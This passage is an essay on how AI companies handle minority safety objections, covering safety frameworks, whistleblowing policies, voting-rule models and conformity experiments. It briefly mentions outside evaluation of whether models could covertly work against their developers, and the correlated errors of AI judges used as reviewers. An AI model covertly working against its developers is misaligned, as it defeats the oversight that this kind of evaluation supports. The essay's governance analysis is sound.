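# Protection of dissent and minority safety judgements inside leading AI companies

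## What can be protected when a minority at an AI company objects

A minority safety judgement is a view about the risk of an AI model or practice, held by people who are fewer or less powerful than those who make the decision. For example, a researcher who tests models for danger at a leading AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic might conclude that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, or that its safeguards would fail against a determined user. The executives who decide on the release might look at the same results and disagree.

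Companies and legislatures have created several kinds of protection for cases where a minority objects, including safety boards (standing bodies of staff or directors that review the risks of models), dissent channels (set routes for sending an objection past one's own manager), company rules against retaliation, and whistleblower statutes. Some of these protect the employee who objects, and others protect her judgement.

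### The path of a model decision

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that particular capabilities require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include timetables for testing during training and before and after release, conditions for halting development, and some internal and external oversight.

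OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages in a model's development and use. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, it becomes available to people and organisations more broadly. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

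Training has recently become a separate decision point. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, a phase of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. The company aspires to make this documentation a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those common in aviation and nuclear power.

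In a typical review before release, staff run evaluations, which are tests that approximate whether a model can do something dangerous. They may add evidence from outside testers and from experts who probe the model's behaviour. They compare the results with thresholds the company set beforehand, and write up what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. A safety board of senior staff then assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the leadership can approve or reject the board's recommendations, and a committee of directors oversees those decisions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, the company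 also documents why it accepts the remaining risk and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. The framework does not require it to document who disagreed.

These rules change often. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. With the April 2026 version, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers a pause appropriate. That freedom belongs to the company, so an employee who wants a pause still has to persuade the people who exercise it.

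A researcher can object at any of these steps, because each involves judgement. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. No test measures that directly, so the company uses proxies and then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. For biological weapons, its middle tier of risk begins where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Two competent people can read the same transcripts and disagree about whether the assistance is "meaningful". They can also disagree about whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, whether the filters and monitoring reduce the danger enough, and whether new evidence after release should reopen the decision.

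### Person, record and decision

Protecting the person means having rules against punishing someone for objecting. Protecting the record means having rules that require someone to write the objection down, keep it, and show it to those who decide or oversee. Protecting the decision means having rules that let an objection delay, reopen or block what the company intends to do.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company tests a model and concludes that it would help a novice grow a dangerous virus. She sends her manager a four-page memo. He thinks she has read too much into the results, and tells the safety board in one line that the team "discussed" the threshold. The model ships on schedule. She keeps her job and gets her usual raise, but nothing protects her judgement or the memo, which nobody can find a year later, after a reorganisation.

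In another version of the case, the board receives the whole memo, files it with a written reply and releases the model anyway. Her objection stays on record, but her manager dismisses her in the next round of cuts for being difficult. Alternatively, the board reads her results and delays the release by six weeks, but the minutes give "engineering" as the reason, and her manager moves her to a team where she will test nothing important. In that version her objection changes the decision, but the minutes don't show it and she loses her role.

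Job security for dissenters and a record of their objections support each other. A researcher who keeps her job can warn again, and a record lets directors, or investigators after an accident, see that somebody gave a warning. A record also makes it possible to count overrides, which are decisions that someone with authority makes against a stated safety objection. If a researcher's memo never reaches the board, directors can truthfully report that they overrode nobody. But neither job security nor a complete record slows a release. If the harm she feared is irreversible, proof that she was right can only help with later decisions.

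### Disagreement and misconduct

A researcher who finds that colleagues skipped a required test or falsified a score can report misconduct, because an investigator can establish whether someone broke a rule. She has no breach to report if she thinks they interpreted a genuine score too favourably. Most disputes about a model's risk are probably of this second kind, because so much of the assessment depends on judgement.

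OpenAI's employees no longer need to suspect a violation to raise a concern about AI safety. The company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed AI safety among the reportable violations of law, regulation or company policy. The January 2026 version (OpenAI, 2026) separates "AI Safety Concerns" from "Misconduct" and defines them as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society.

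OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, the company checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. For a safety concern, the compliance team works with subject-matter experts to determine whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. The reviewers may conclude that the right people were involved, or they may escalate the concern to a higher or more independent decision-maker, up to a board committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and its description of the procedure doesn't mention a check for conflicts of interest.

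A review of the decision process can catch a decision made by the wrong people or based on missing data. It helps less when the researcher's superiors consulted everyone and had her memo, but still reached the wrong conclusion about the virus.

Much whistleblowing law has the same difficulty because it was developed to address wrongdoing. In Transformer's late 2025 news report *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that rules protecting disclosures of lawbreaking might not easily cover someone with an existential concern about a model. Company rules can be just as narrow. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for better reporting systems, notes that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy and is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing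 policy. Anthropic expanded it in 2026 to let employees make informal inquiries, but these also concern possible violations, not objections that the Responsible Scaling Policy itself permits too much risk.

When a company rewrites its framework, it also changes what employees can report as a breach. Once it drops a requirement, an employee who objects that the company no longer meets it is expressing a difference of opinion.

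### Internal, external and public whistleblowing

Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger. It is internal when the report stays within the company, external when it goes to an authority such as a regulator, and public when it goes to the press or to everyone. Arguing against a release in a launch meeting is ordinary work, not whistleblowing. OpenAI encourages staff to raise concerns this way first because, it says, resolving a safety concern takes a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable doing so, or thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to the compliance team or use an anonymous reporting line.

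She may also go straight to an outside authority without telling the company first. OpenAI's list of authorities includes Congress, federal agencies and California's attorney general, and the company promises protection from retaliation for reports made in good faith. Protection for going public is much narrower. In the policy's appendix for the European Union, OpenAI explains that the law may protect a public disclosure if earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if the employee reasonably fears that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures. This matters in safety disputes because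 the evidence that a model is dangerous may consist of the test results and training methods that a company guards most closely.

Conversations with outside safety researchers do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. They are part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information, and they call that a pretext.

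Transformer's reporter, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, found that they usually first raise a concern informally, often more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel and fail before they approach journalists or legislators. Reporting internally is not necessarily safe. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws, and infers that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure alone cannot establish this, because if nearly everyone reports internally first, internal reporters will make up most of the cases even if each faces only a modest risk. AIWI's other warning is better supported. A company policy does not create enforceable rights unless it explicitly says so, and American technology companies typically employ people at will, which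 gives managers wide discretion to dismiss them.

### Why being overruled matters, and when it is fair

A researcher whose colleagues reject her view of an unreleased model cannot take that view to another laboratory and test it there, as she could in many sciences. The company holds the model, the training data and the results, and her duty of confidentiality continues after she leaves. Some potentially catastrophic risks could also emerge long before release, as Transformer notes, when outsiders may not know that the model exists. Joining a more cautious company gives her more receptive colleagues but doesn't stop the first company from releasing its model, and the consequences may fall on people who have no connection to either.

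OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. In September 2026 it wrote that whether and how to proceed with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors, must depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. For now, leaders at a few companies make many of the decisions that come before that one. If one view of the risk prevails among them, people who disagree may have nowhere else to act on their view unless a government takes it up.

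However, objectors can be wrong, and a company cannot halt whenever one of them speaks. A large safety team will often include someone who thinks the safety margin is too thin. If every member had a veto, the most anxious member would decide when to release, and the rest would have no more say than a lone objector has now. Executives also fear, reasonably according to Transformer, that generous protections could make a company unmanageable or let staff release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

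Being overruled is not mistreatment either. OpenAI advises employees who dislike an outcome to ask whether it came from good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and if so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is a fair standard for most workplaces. A researcher who puts her case to the decision-makers and gets a reasoned answer has no grievance merely because she lost. A researcher has a stronger complaint if the decision-makers never saw her evidence, or if they alone judged whether the debate had been meaningful.

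Retaliation can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary management. OpenAI counts it as retaliation to reduce someone's responsibilities because she raised a concern, but excludes honest feedback and performance management. A manager who has lost confidence in a persistent objector may sincerely believe he is managing her performance.

### What outsiders cannot see

Evidence on whether minority judgements survive comes from the theory of decision rules, experiments on dissent in groups, company charters and policies, statutes, reports of individual cases, surveys of employees, and the records of nuclear regulation, spaceflight and diplomacy. Charters and statutes set out what ought to happen. It is much harder to learn what did happen inside an AI company, because dissent can succeed or be suppressed without anyone outside hearing about it.

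Outsiders don't hear about objections that are settled quietly, whether engineers strengthen a safeguard and the release slips by a fortnight, or managers suppress the objection and the model ships. The cases that reach the press come disproportionately from people for whom the internal routes failed and who were willing to accept the consequences of speaking publicly. Even a visible pause is ambiguous. OpenAI has explained that it holds back models, including GPT‑6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, but this does not show whether a minority had to fight for the delay or the leadership wanted it from the start.

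Companies could publish how often employees use their reporting channels and how each case ended. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, has pressed for this. Transformer reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to it. Such figures would help, though a low count could mean either that staff had few concerns or that they were afraid to report them.

Outside evaluators working within the companies see more, but there are conditions on what they can publish. METR, which took part in a 2026 pilot at OpenAI, said that the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI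 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

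## Theory: how decision rules treat a single objection

When reviewers disagree about whether a model is safe, the company's decision depends on how it combines their judgements. Economists have worked out how different rules turn individual mistakes into collective ones. Their models leave out most office politics, but can be used to calculate what a company gains and loses by giving weight to one objector.

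### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; journal version 1986) compares two ways of organising people who evaluate projects and sometimes misjudge them. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two bureaus in turn. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can accept it, so a project that the first firm rejects gets another chance.

Let p be the probability that a single evaluator approves a given project. The hierarchy accepts it with probability p², and the polyarchy with probability p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p), whether the project is good or bad. Requiring several approvals therefore rejects more bad projects and more good ones.

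That difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability of a mixed review, in which one evaluator approves and the other objects. When the evaluators agree, both structures produce the same decision. When they disagree, the single objection blocks the project in a hierarchy but not in a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that the better structure depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth accepting on average. If good and bad projects are equally common and equally consequential, the polyarchy does better when an evaluator is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

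"Hierarchy" has a narrower meaning in the model than in ordinary speech. The lower bureau can end a project before the upper bureau sees it. At a company whose leadership can override its safety board, an objection from below does not end a project, so the structure is closer to a single evaluator who takes advice.

### Three reviewers

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees that accept a project if enough members approve. The same arithmetic applies to a safety board. In an invented example, three independent reviewers examine each model, and each objects to an unsafe model with probability 0.6 and to a safe model with probability 0.1.

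Suppose first that the company needs two objections to block a release. For an unsafe model, the probability that exactly two reviewers object is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who approves. The probability that all three object is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the rule blocks 64.8% of unsafe models. It also blocks 2.8% of safe models, since 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If one objection is enough to block a model, a model passes only when nobody objects. That happens with probability 0.4³ = 0.064 for an unsafe model and 0.9³ = 0.729 for a safe one. The company now blocks 93.6% of unsafe models, but also 27.1% of safe ones.

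Alternatively, one objection could trigger a fresh review by other people. If these reviewers uphold valid objections 80% of the time and invalid ones 10% of the time, the company blocks 0.936 × 0.8, or about 74.9%, of unsafe models and 0.271 × 0.1, or about 2.7%, of safe ones. Compared with the two-objection rule, this stops ten more unsafe models in every hundred and blocks slightly fewer safe ones. It also takes longer, because more than a quarter of safe models go through a second review. Christensen and Knudsen (2010) found the same kind of trade-off more generally. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) summarises their work as showing that intermediate structures can achieve combinations of error rates that pure hierarchies and polyarchies cannot, but have to consult more people.

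If the fresh reviewers uphold fewer than about 69% of valid objections (0.648 ÷ 0.936), the company catches fewer unsafe models than it would by requiring two objections from the start.

Likelihood ratios help to explain why a second look is a suitable response to a lone objection. A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Exactly one of the three reviewers objects to 28.8% of unsafe models and 24.3% of safe ones, a ratio of about 1.2. If one model in twenty is unsafe, a single objection raises the probability that a model is unsafe only from 5% to about 6%, while a review with no objections lowers it to below 0.5%. A lone objection is therefore weak evidence of danger, but it removes nearly all the reassurance that unanimous approval would have given.

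Out of 2,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe, a one-person veto would stop about 19 more unsafe models than the fresh review but block about 463 more safe ones. The veto is therefore better only if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 25 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. That is probably true of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and probably not of one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

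### When reviewers share a blind spot

These figures assume the reviewers make their mistakes independently. But reviewers at one company may have trained in the same methods and may rely on the same tests. Suppose a quarter of unsafe models have a flaw none of the three reviewers can detect, and each reviewer objects to each of the remaining unsafe models with probability 0.8. Each reviewer still catches 60% of unsafe models overall (0.75 × 0.8), and their false alarms stay independent.

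| Rule | Unsafe models blocked, independent reviewers | Unsafe models blocked, shared blind spot | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objections block | 64.8% | 67.2% | 2.8% |
| One objection blocks | 93.6% | 74.4% | 27.1% |
| One objection triggers a fresh review | 74.9% | 59.5% | 2.7% |

With the blind spot, the probability that at least one reviewer objects to an unsafe model is 0.75 × (1 − 0.2³), or 74.4%. The fresh review upholds 80% of those objections, so it blocks 59.5% of unsafe models. The two-objection rule now does better, blocking 0.75 × (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³), or 67.2%. This is because when one reviewer can see a flaw, the others now usually see it too, and a lone objection is more often a mistake.

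A lack of objections also becomes less reassuring. In this version nobody objects to 25.6% of unsafe models, compared with 6.4% before, and a model approved unanimously is slightly more likely to be unsafe than one approved by two votes to one. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a more general mathematical model and find that unanimous approval can be a sign of shared error when reviewers' errors overlap more on bad cases than on good ones. They also prove that as the overlap becomes complete, every voting rule for a committee of fixed size gives the same result as a single reviewer. In the example, the company would then block 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, however many objections it required.

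Li and Hai measured how strongly errors were correlated among 28 language models, using 174,384 votes on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they asked the same model repeatedly, its errors were almost perfectly correlated. Openly available models from different families still had average correlations of about 0.6. These figures can't be applied to people on a safety board, but they are a reason for caution when a company tries to add independent reviewers by adding more AI judges. In the same data, most of the improvement over majority voting came from setting the threshold according to how serious each kind of error is, and allowing for shared errors added a smaller gain.

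The value of a lone objection rises again when reviewers know different things, and outvoting the objector is most dangerous when only she is qualified to see the problem. Sah and Stiglitz treat committee members as equally able, but a safety board might contain one biologist and two software engineers. Suppose a model has a biological flaw that the biologist detects with probability 0.8, while each engineer objects at the usual false-alarm rate of 0.1. The two-objection rule would block this model only 15.4% of the time. The fresh review would block it 67% of the time if it included someone who understood the biology.

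Reviewers may also change their behaviour when the rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz found that evaluators in a hierarchy approve projects more readily than those in a polyarchy, partly because they know somebody else will check. A reviewer on a board where anyone can block might be less strict for the same reason. If an objection leads only to a second review, reviewers may object more freely, which would catch more real flaws but lengthen the queue for second reviews.

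### The case against vetoes, and the replies

A one-person veto works worse as the group grows. If twenty people can each block a release and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a safe model, somebody will object to 88% of safe models (1 − 0.9²⁰). Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of required approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of new members, so a larger board should tolerate more objections.

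Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the problem a more general form. In their model, each member of a group wants to act for the common good and estimates an action's value with some random error. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so the group acts too often. Giving every member a veto lets the most pessimistic one decide, and the group then acts too rarely. Bostrom and his colleagues describe this as the same curse "with merely the sign reversed". When the true value lies one standard deviation of error away from zero, each person gets the sign wrong about 16% of the time, and the probability that at least one of four people gets it wrong is about half. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the same reasoning to a single person's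 power to stop others.

Nobody in this model is selfish or unusually careless. A reviewer can reduce the problem by asking what it would mean if she were the only one to object. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious she should be when the value of the action is uncertain. In the version for vetoes, a reviewer who shares veto power with three others should block the action only if her estimate of its value is at least one standard deviation below zero. They also recommend that reviewers share evidence before deciding or hold a majority vote, which limits the influence of one extreme estimate.

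An objector may have motives other than an honest concern for the common good. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can each veto a resolution, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that some vetoes serve national interests while others reflect an honest view of the common good. At an AI company, a manager who wants a rival team's computing budget could call his objection a safety concern. The committee models leave this out because Sah and Stiglitz assume that members share the same goals and differ only in judgement. A fresh review offers some protection against strategic objections, since the objector has to convince people who have nothing to gain from the delay.

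Executives can also respond to a veto by choosing reviewers who are less likely to use it. Suppose they replace the three reviewers in the example with more agreeable people, who each object to unsafe models with probability 0.3 and to safe ones with probability 0.05. A one-person veto would then block about 66% of unsafe models and about 14% of safe ones. The original reviewers blocked almost as many unsafe models under the two-objection rule, and only about a fifth as many safe ones. In related work, *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised. If one executive appoints the whole board, the board's judgement is likely to depend heavily on that executive's judgement.

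Defenders of lone objectors reply that groups already discourage dissent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, lists loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost promotions and conformity among the forces that hold people back, and argues that a general rule of deference would only add to them. Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. If he had followed an imagined vote among those colleagues, he would have stayed silent. But they answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They add that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference and still be a real source of error. How much members of a safety team defer is an empirical question, and experiments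 with lone dissenters offer some evidence on it.

The model's assumption that everyone aims at the common good is also doubtful inside a company. Executives judging a release may have bonuses, investors or a competitor's launch date in mind. If those interests push most of the board towards approval, a majority vote will not cancel the error.

Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a vote limited to those able to act could leave out millions of people whom the action affects, and could favour people who developed the ability to act because they already approved of the action. People who distrust a technology may never join the company that builds it. A lone objector on a safety board could be in the majority among outside experts or the public.

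Relative to other developers, the company itself is the unilateralist. If five developers can each release a dangerous capability, the one most optimistic about the risk is likely to release it first. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observes that laws, markets and professional review often keep the curse in check, so individuals do not need to correct for it. He thinks it remains serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three. In his view, a large technology company should not rely on its own initial judgement of an innovation. An internal objection that delays a release can partly correct for the company's optimism about the risk.

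Together, these arguments favour letting a single objector delay a decision and have others reconsider it, but permanently veto it only where the possible harm is very large. They do not establish how long the delay should last, and even a short one can do a company significant harm if a competitor is making progress.

### Leaving, objecting or staying silent

A decision rule can only count objections that people make. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1970) wrote that people can respond to a failing firm, organisation or state by leaving, which he called exit, or by trying to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty can lead them to choose voice over exit. In a later essay on the book, he explained that he had generally treated exit as no burden unless loyalty held someone back, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money.

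A researcher who disagrees with a release has reason to object when the chance of changing the decision, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds the harm she would suffer for objecting. Rules against retaliation reduce that harm. A right to a fresh review raises the chance of success, and a record allows others to consider her objection later even if she loses now. If she is safe from dismissal but certain that nobody will listen, she may still say nothing. She is also likely to stay silent when she has much to lose both by speaking and by leaving, for instance because she would forfeit valuable shares if she resigned.

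Exit weakens the voice of those who remain. Hirschman argued that the damage is greatest when an organisation's most valuable members, or the customers who care most about quality, leave first. In the biologist example, the probability that anyone objects to the biological flaw is about 84%. If she resigns and another engineer takes her seat, it falls to 27%, and those objections are only the usual false alarms. Her departure may suit the leadership. In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, Hirschman wrote that the powerful in a "lazy monopoly" may want to create "limited opportunities for exit" for people whose voice is uncomfortable.

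Hirschman described emigrants who stopped caring about the communities they had left because they had escaped the conditions that made them unhappy. A researcher who fears a catastrophe cannot escape it by resigning, but she can try to combine exit with voice by explaining publicly why she left. Hirschman thought people who made a spectacle of leaving came closer to voice than those who left quietly. But he also discussed the "extreme reluctance" of American officials to resign in protest, so the number of public resignations is a poor measure of how many people disagree.

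### Weighing evidence about a company

Outsiders can use the likelihood ratio, as the safety board does, to assess whether a company protects minority judgements. Here the ratio is how many times as likely a piece of evidence is to appear at a company where objections can change decisions as at one where they cannot. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. All the numbers below are illustrative.

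Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that objections can change a company's decisions. The company then publishes a policy that welcomes dissent. Perhaps 95% of companies that listen to objectors would publish such a policy, but so would 75% of those that don't, because a policy is easy to write and both recruits and regulators expect one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27, which raises the probability only to 30%. The absence of a policy would be more informative, because its likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.2, would lower the probability to about 6%.

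Suppose documents show the leadership planning a release, a minority objecting on safety grounds, and the leadership reversing its decision because of the objection. If outsiders would see such a case at 30% of companies that listen and 3% of those that don't, the ratio is 10 and the probability that the company listens rises from 25% to 77%. The evidence is strong because a company that ignores objections would rarely have such a reversal to document. An announcement of a delay, with no sign that anyone objected, is much weaker evidence.

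Companies can also choose which episodes to publish. Some that usually ignore their staff may give way once under press pressure and then advertise the case. If outsiders would therefore find a documented reversal at 15% of such companies, the ratio drops to 2, and finding one raises the probability only from 25% to 40%. Finding no reversal is weak evidence against a company, because outsiders would not see most reversals even at a company that listens. With the original figures, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.97, which lowers the probability from 25% to about 19%.

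Several reports are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Two newspapers that rely on the same leaked memo provide one piece of evidence, just as three reviewers who rely on the same test may provide one judgement. A reversal also does not show how the company treated the objector afterwards.

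## Experiments: what a lone dissenter does to a group

The calculations for safety boards assumed that each reviewer reports what she thinks. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how often people do that when everyone around them disagrees. In later experiments, they examined how a dissenter affects the majority's thinking.

### One ally against a unanimous group

In the best-known of these experiments, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Only one person in each room was a real subject. The other six to eight were working with Asch, and in certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud, most of them before the subject spoke. The task was easy, yet the 123 subjects gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time in those rounds (Franzen and Mader, 2023, *The power of social influence*).

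Asch also ran a version in which one confederate gave the correct answer. In *Scientific American* in 1955, he reported that subjects with such a partner went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Even when the dissenter chose a line further from the truth than the majority's, subjects made errors only 9% of the time. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so any challenge, even a mistaken one, frees other people.

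A reviewer with private doubts is therefore more likely to voice them if a colleague has already done so. A company could use this by asking every safety board member for a written judgement before the meeting and then circulating them all, so that people with the same worry find out about each other. A confidential reporting line that sends each concern separately to a compliance team protects the objector but keeps her from learning that others agree with her.

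Asch's main result has held up well. Franzen and Mader cite a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25%. They also cite more recent studies of students in Japan (25%) and in Bosnia and Herzegovina (35%). *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* also describes the effect as consistent across many settings. In 2021, Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 people, each facing five confederates, and found an error rate of 33%.

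They also tested whether people conform only because they gain nothing by answering correctly. They promised half the subjects one Swiss franc for each correct judgement, and the error rate in that group was 25%. The money reduced conformity, but most of it remained.

Higher stakes may increase conformity when the question is hard. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues, summarised by Franzen and Mader, 90 participants tried to identify a suspect while two confederates gave wrong answers. A prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. The sample was small, and other studies of incentives contradict one another. But the result is plausible, because people who badly want to be right and can't tell what the answer is have good reason to look to others. Reviewers deciding whether a model could help someone make a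 pathogen are in much the same position.

Many of their judgements are also less clear-cut than the length of a line. Franzen and Mader asked the same subjects about Swiss politics, where no answer is correct. 72% of subjects agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates had all said so, compared with 29% when the confederates had all said the opposite. Across five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The gap compares groups under pressure in opposite directions, so pressure from one side alone would probably move people less.

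### Sincere critics and appointed ones

If nobody on a board objects, the company can appoint someone to object. In 1587, the Catholic Church introduced a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Nemeth compared this technique with sincere dissent in two experiments, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and all initially favoured less than $150,000. In the scripted messages each participant received, two supposed colleagues agreed with her, and the third either agreed too or argued for a much larger sum. The dissenter made the same arguments in every group, but in some he presented them as his own opinion, and in others the participants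 knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

People may have discounted the advocate because they didn't know what she believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Their groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In every version with a dissenter, a confederate typed the same objections. She was a sincere dissenter in one version and a devil's advocate in three others. The group didn't know the first advocate's real opinion, knew the second agreed with them, and knew the third believed what she was arguing. The participants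 then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter did better than those who had faced any of the three advocates, and it made no difference what the advocate believed.

The "sincere" dissenter was also following a script, and the difference lay in how the group understood her. A critic's sincerity may therefore not be enough if her colleagues think she is performing a role. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they cannot persuade her to change her position. A company that makes a worried researcher its official sceptic could weaken her case.

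Neither experiment measured whether the groups reached the right decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that more creative solutions are not necessarily better, and that reading a dissenting opinion alone may differ from debating it in a group.

Other research is more favourable to the devil's advocate. In a 1990 review cited by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found that people exposed to one made better judgements than people who were not. The two findings are compatible if an appointed critic is better than none but worse than someone who sincerely disagrees.

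*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) offers the best direct comparison of genuine dissent with a devil's advocate. The experiment placed 201 employees and managers in groups of three, where either everybody favoured the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group looked for information that supported its favourite. Genuine dissent reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did, partly through its effect on the group's confidence. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), drawing on research with groups of two to seven people, also report that a devil's advocate reduces the bias, but less than genuine dissent does.

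A safety board that agrees too easily should therefore look for someone who really disagrees, such as the researcher who wrote the critical memo, before it assigns the role to one of its members. The Church did something similar when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood. It had abolished the traditional office in 1983, but it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics, to argue against her, and then decided that his argument was irrelevant.

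### When each person holds part of the evidence

Members of a safety board may each know different things, like the biologist and the two engineers in the earlier example. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, in which a group has enough information between its members to find the best option, but each member's share points to a worse one. Stasser and Titus published the first such experiment in 1985. They found that 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18% when it was divided among them.

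Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate well for long periods or having a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C was the best, but the researchers distributed information about the attributes among the group members so that no individual could easily see this.

| | Candidate C | Candidates A, B and D, each |
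|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows | 1 strength, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths |
| Only one member knows | 6 strengths, two per member | 6 weaknesses, two per member |
| Each member sees in total | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| The group holds in total | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

In earlier trials of the material, 87% of people who saw everything chose C, but only 11% of those who saw one member's share did. Each student spent 25 minutes rating and memorising the attributes, handed back the information and named a favourite. The experimenters then formed groups with different combinations of favourites. They told the students that each held some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best. Each group had to decide unanimously, with no fixed time limit.

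| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
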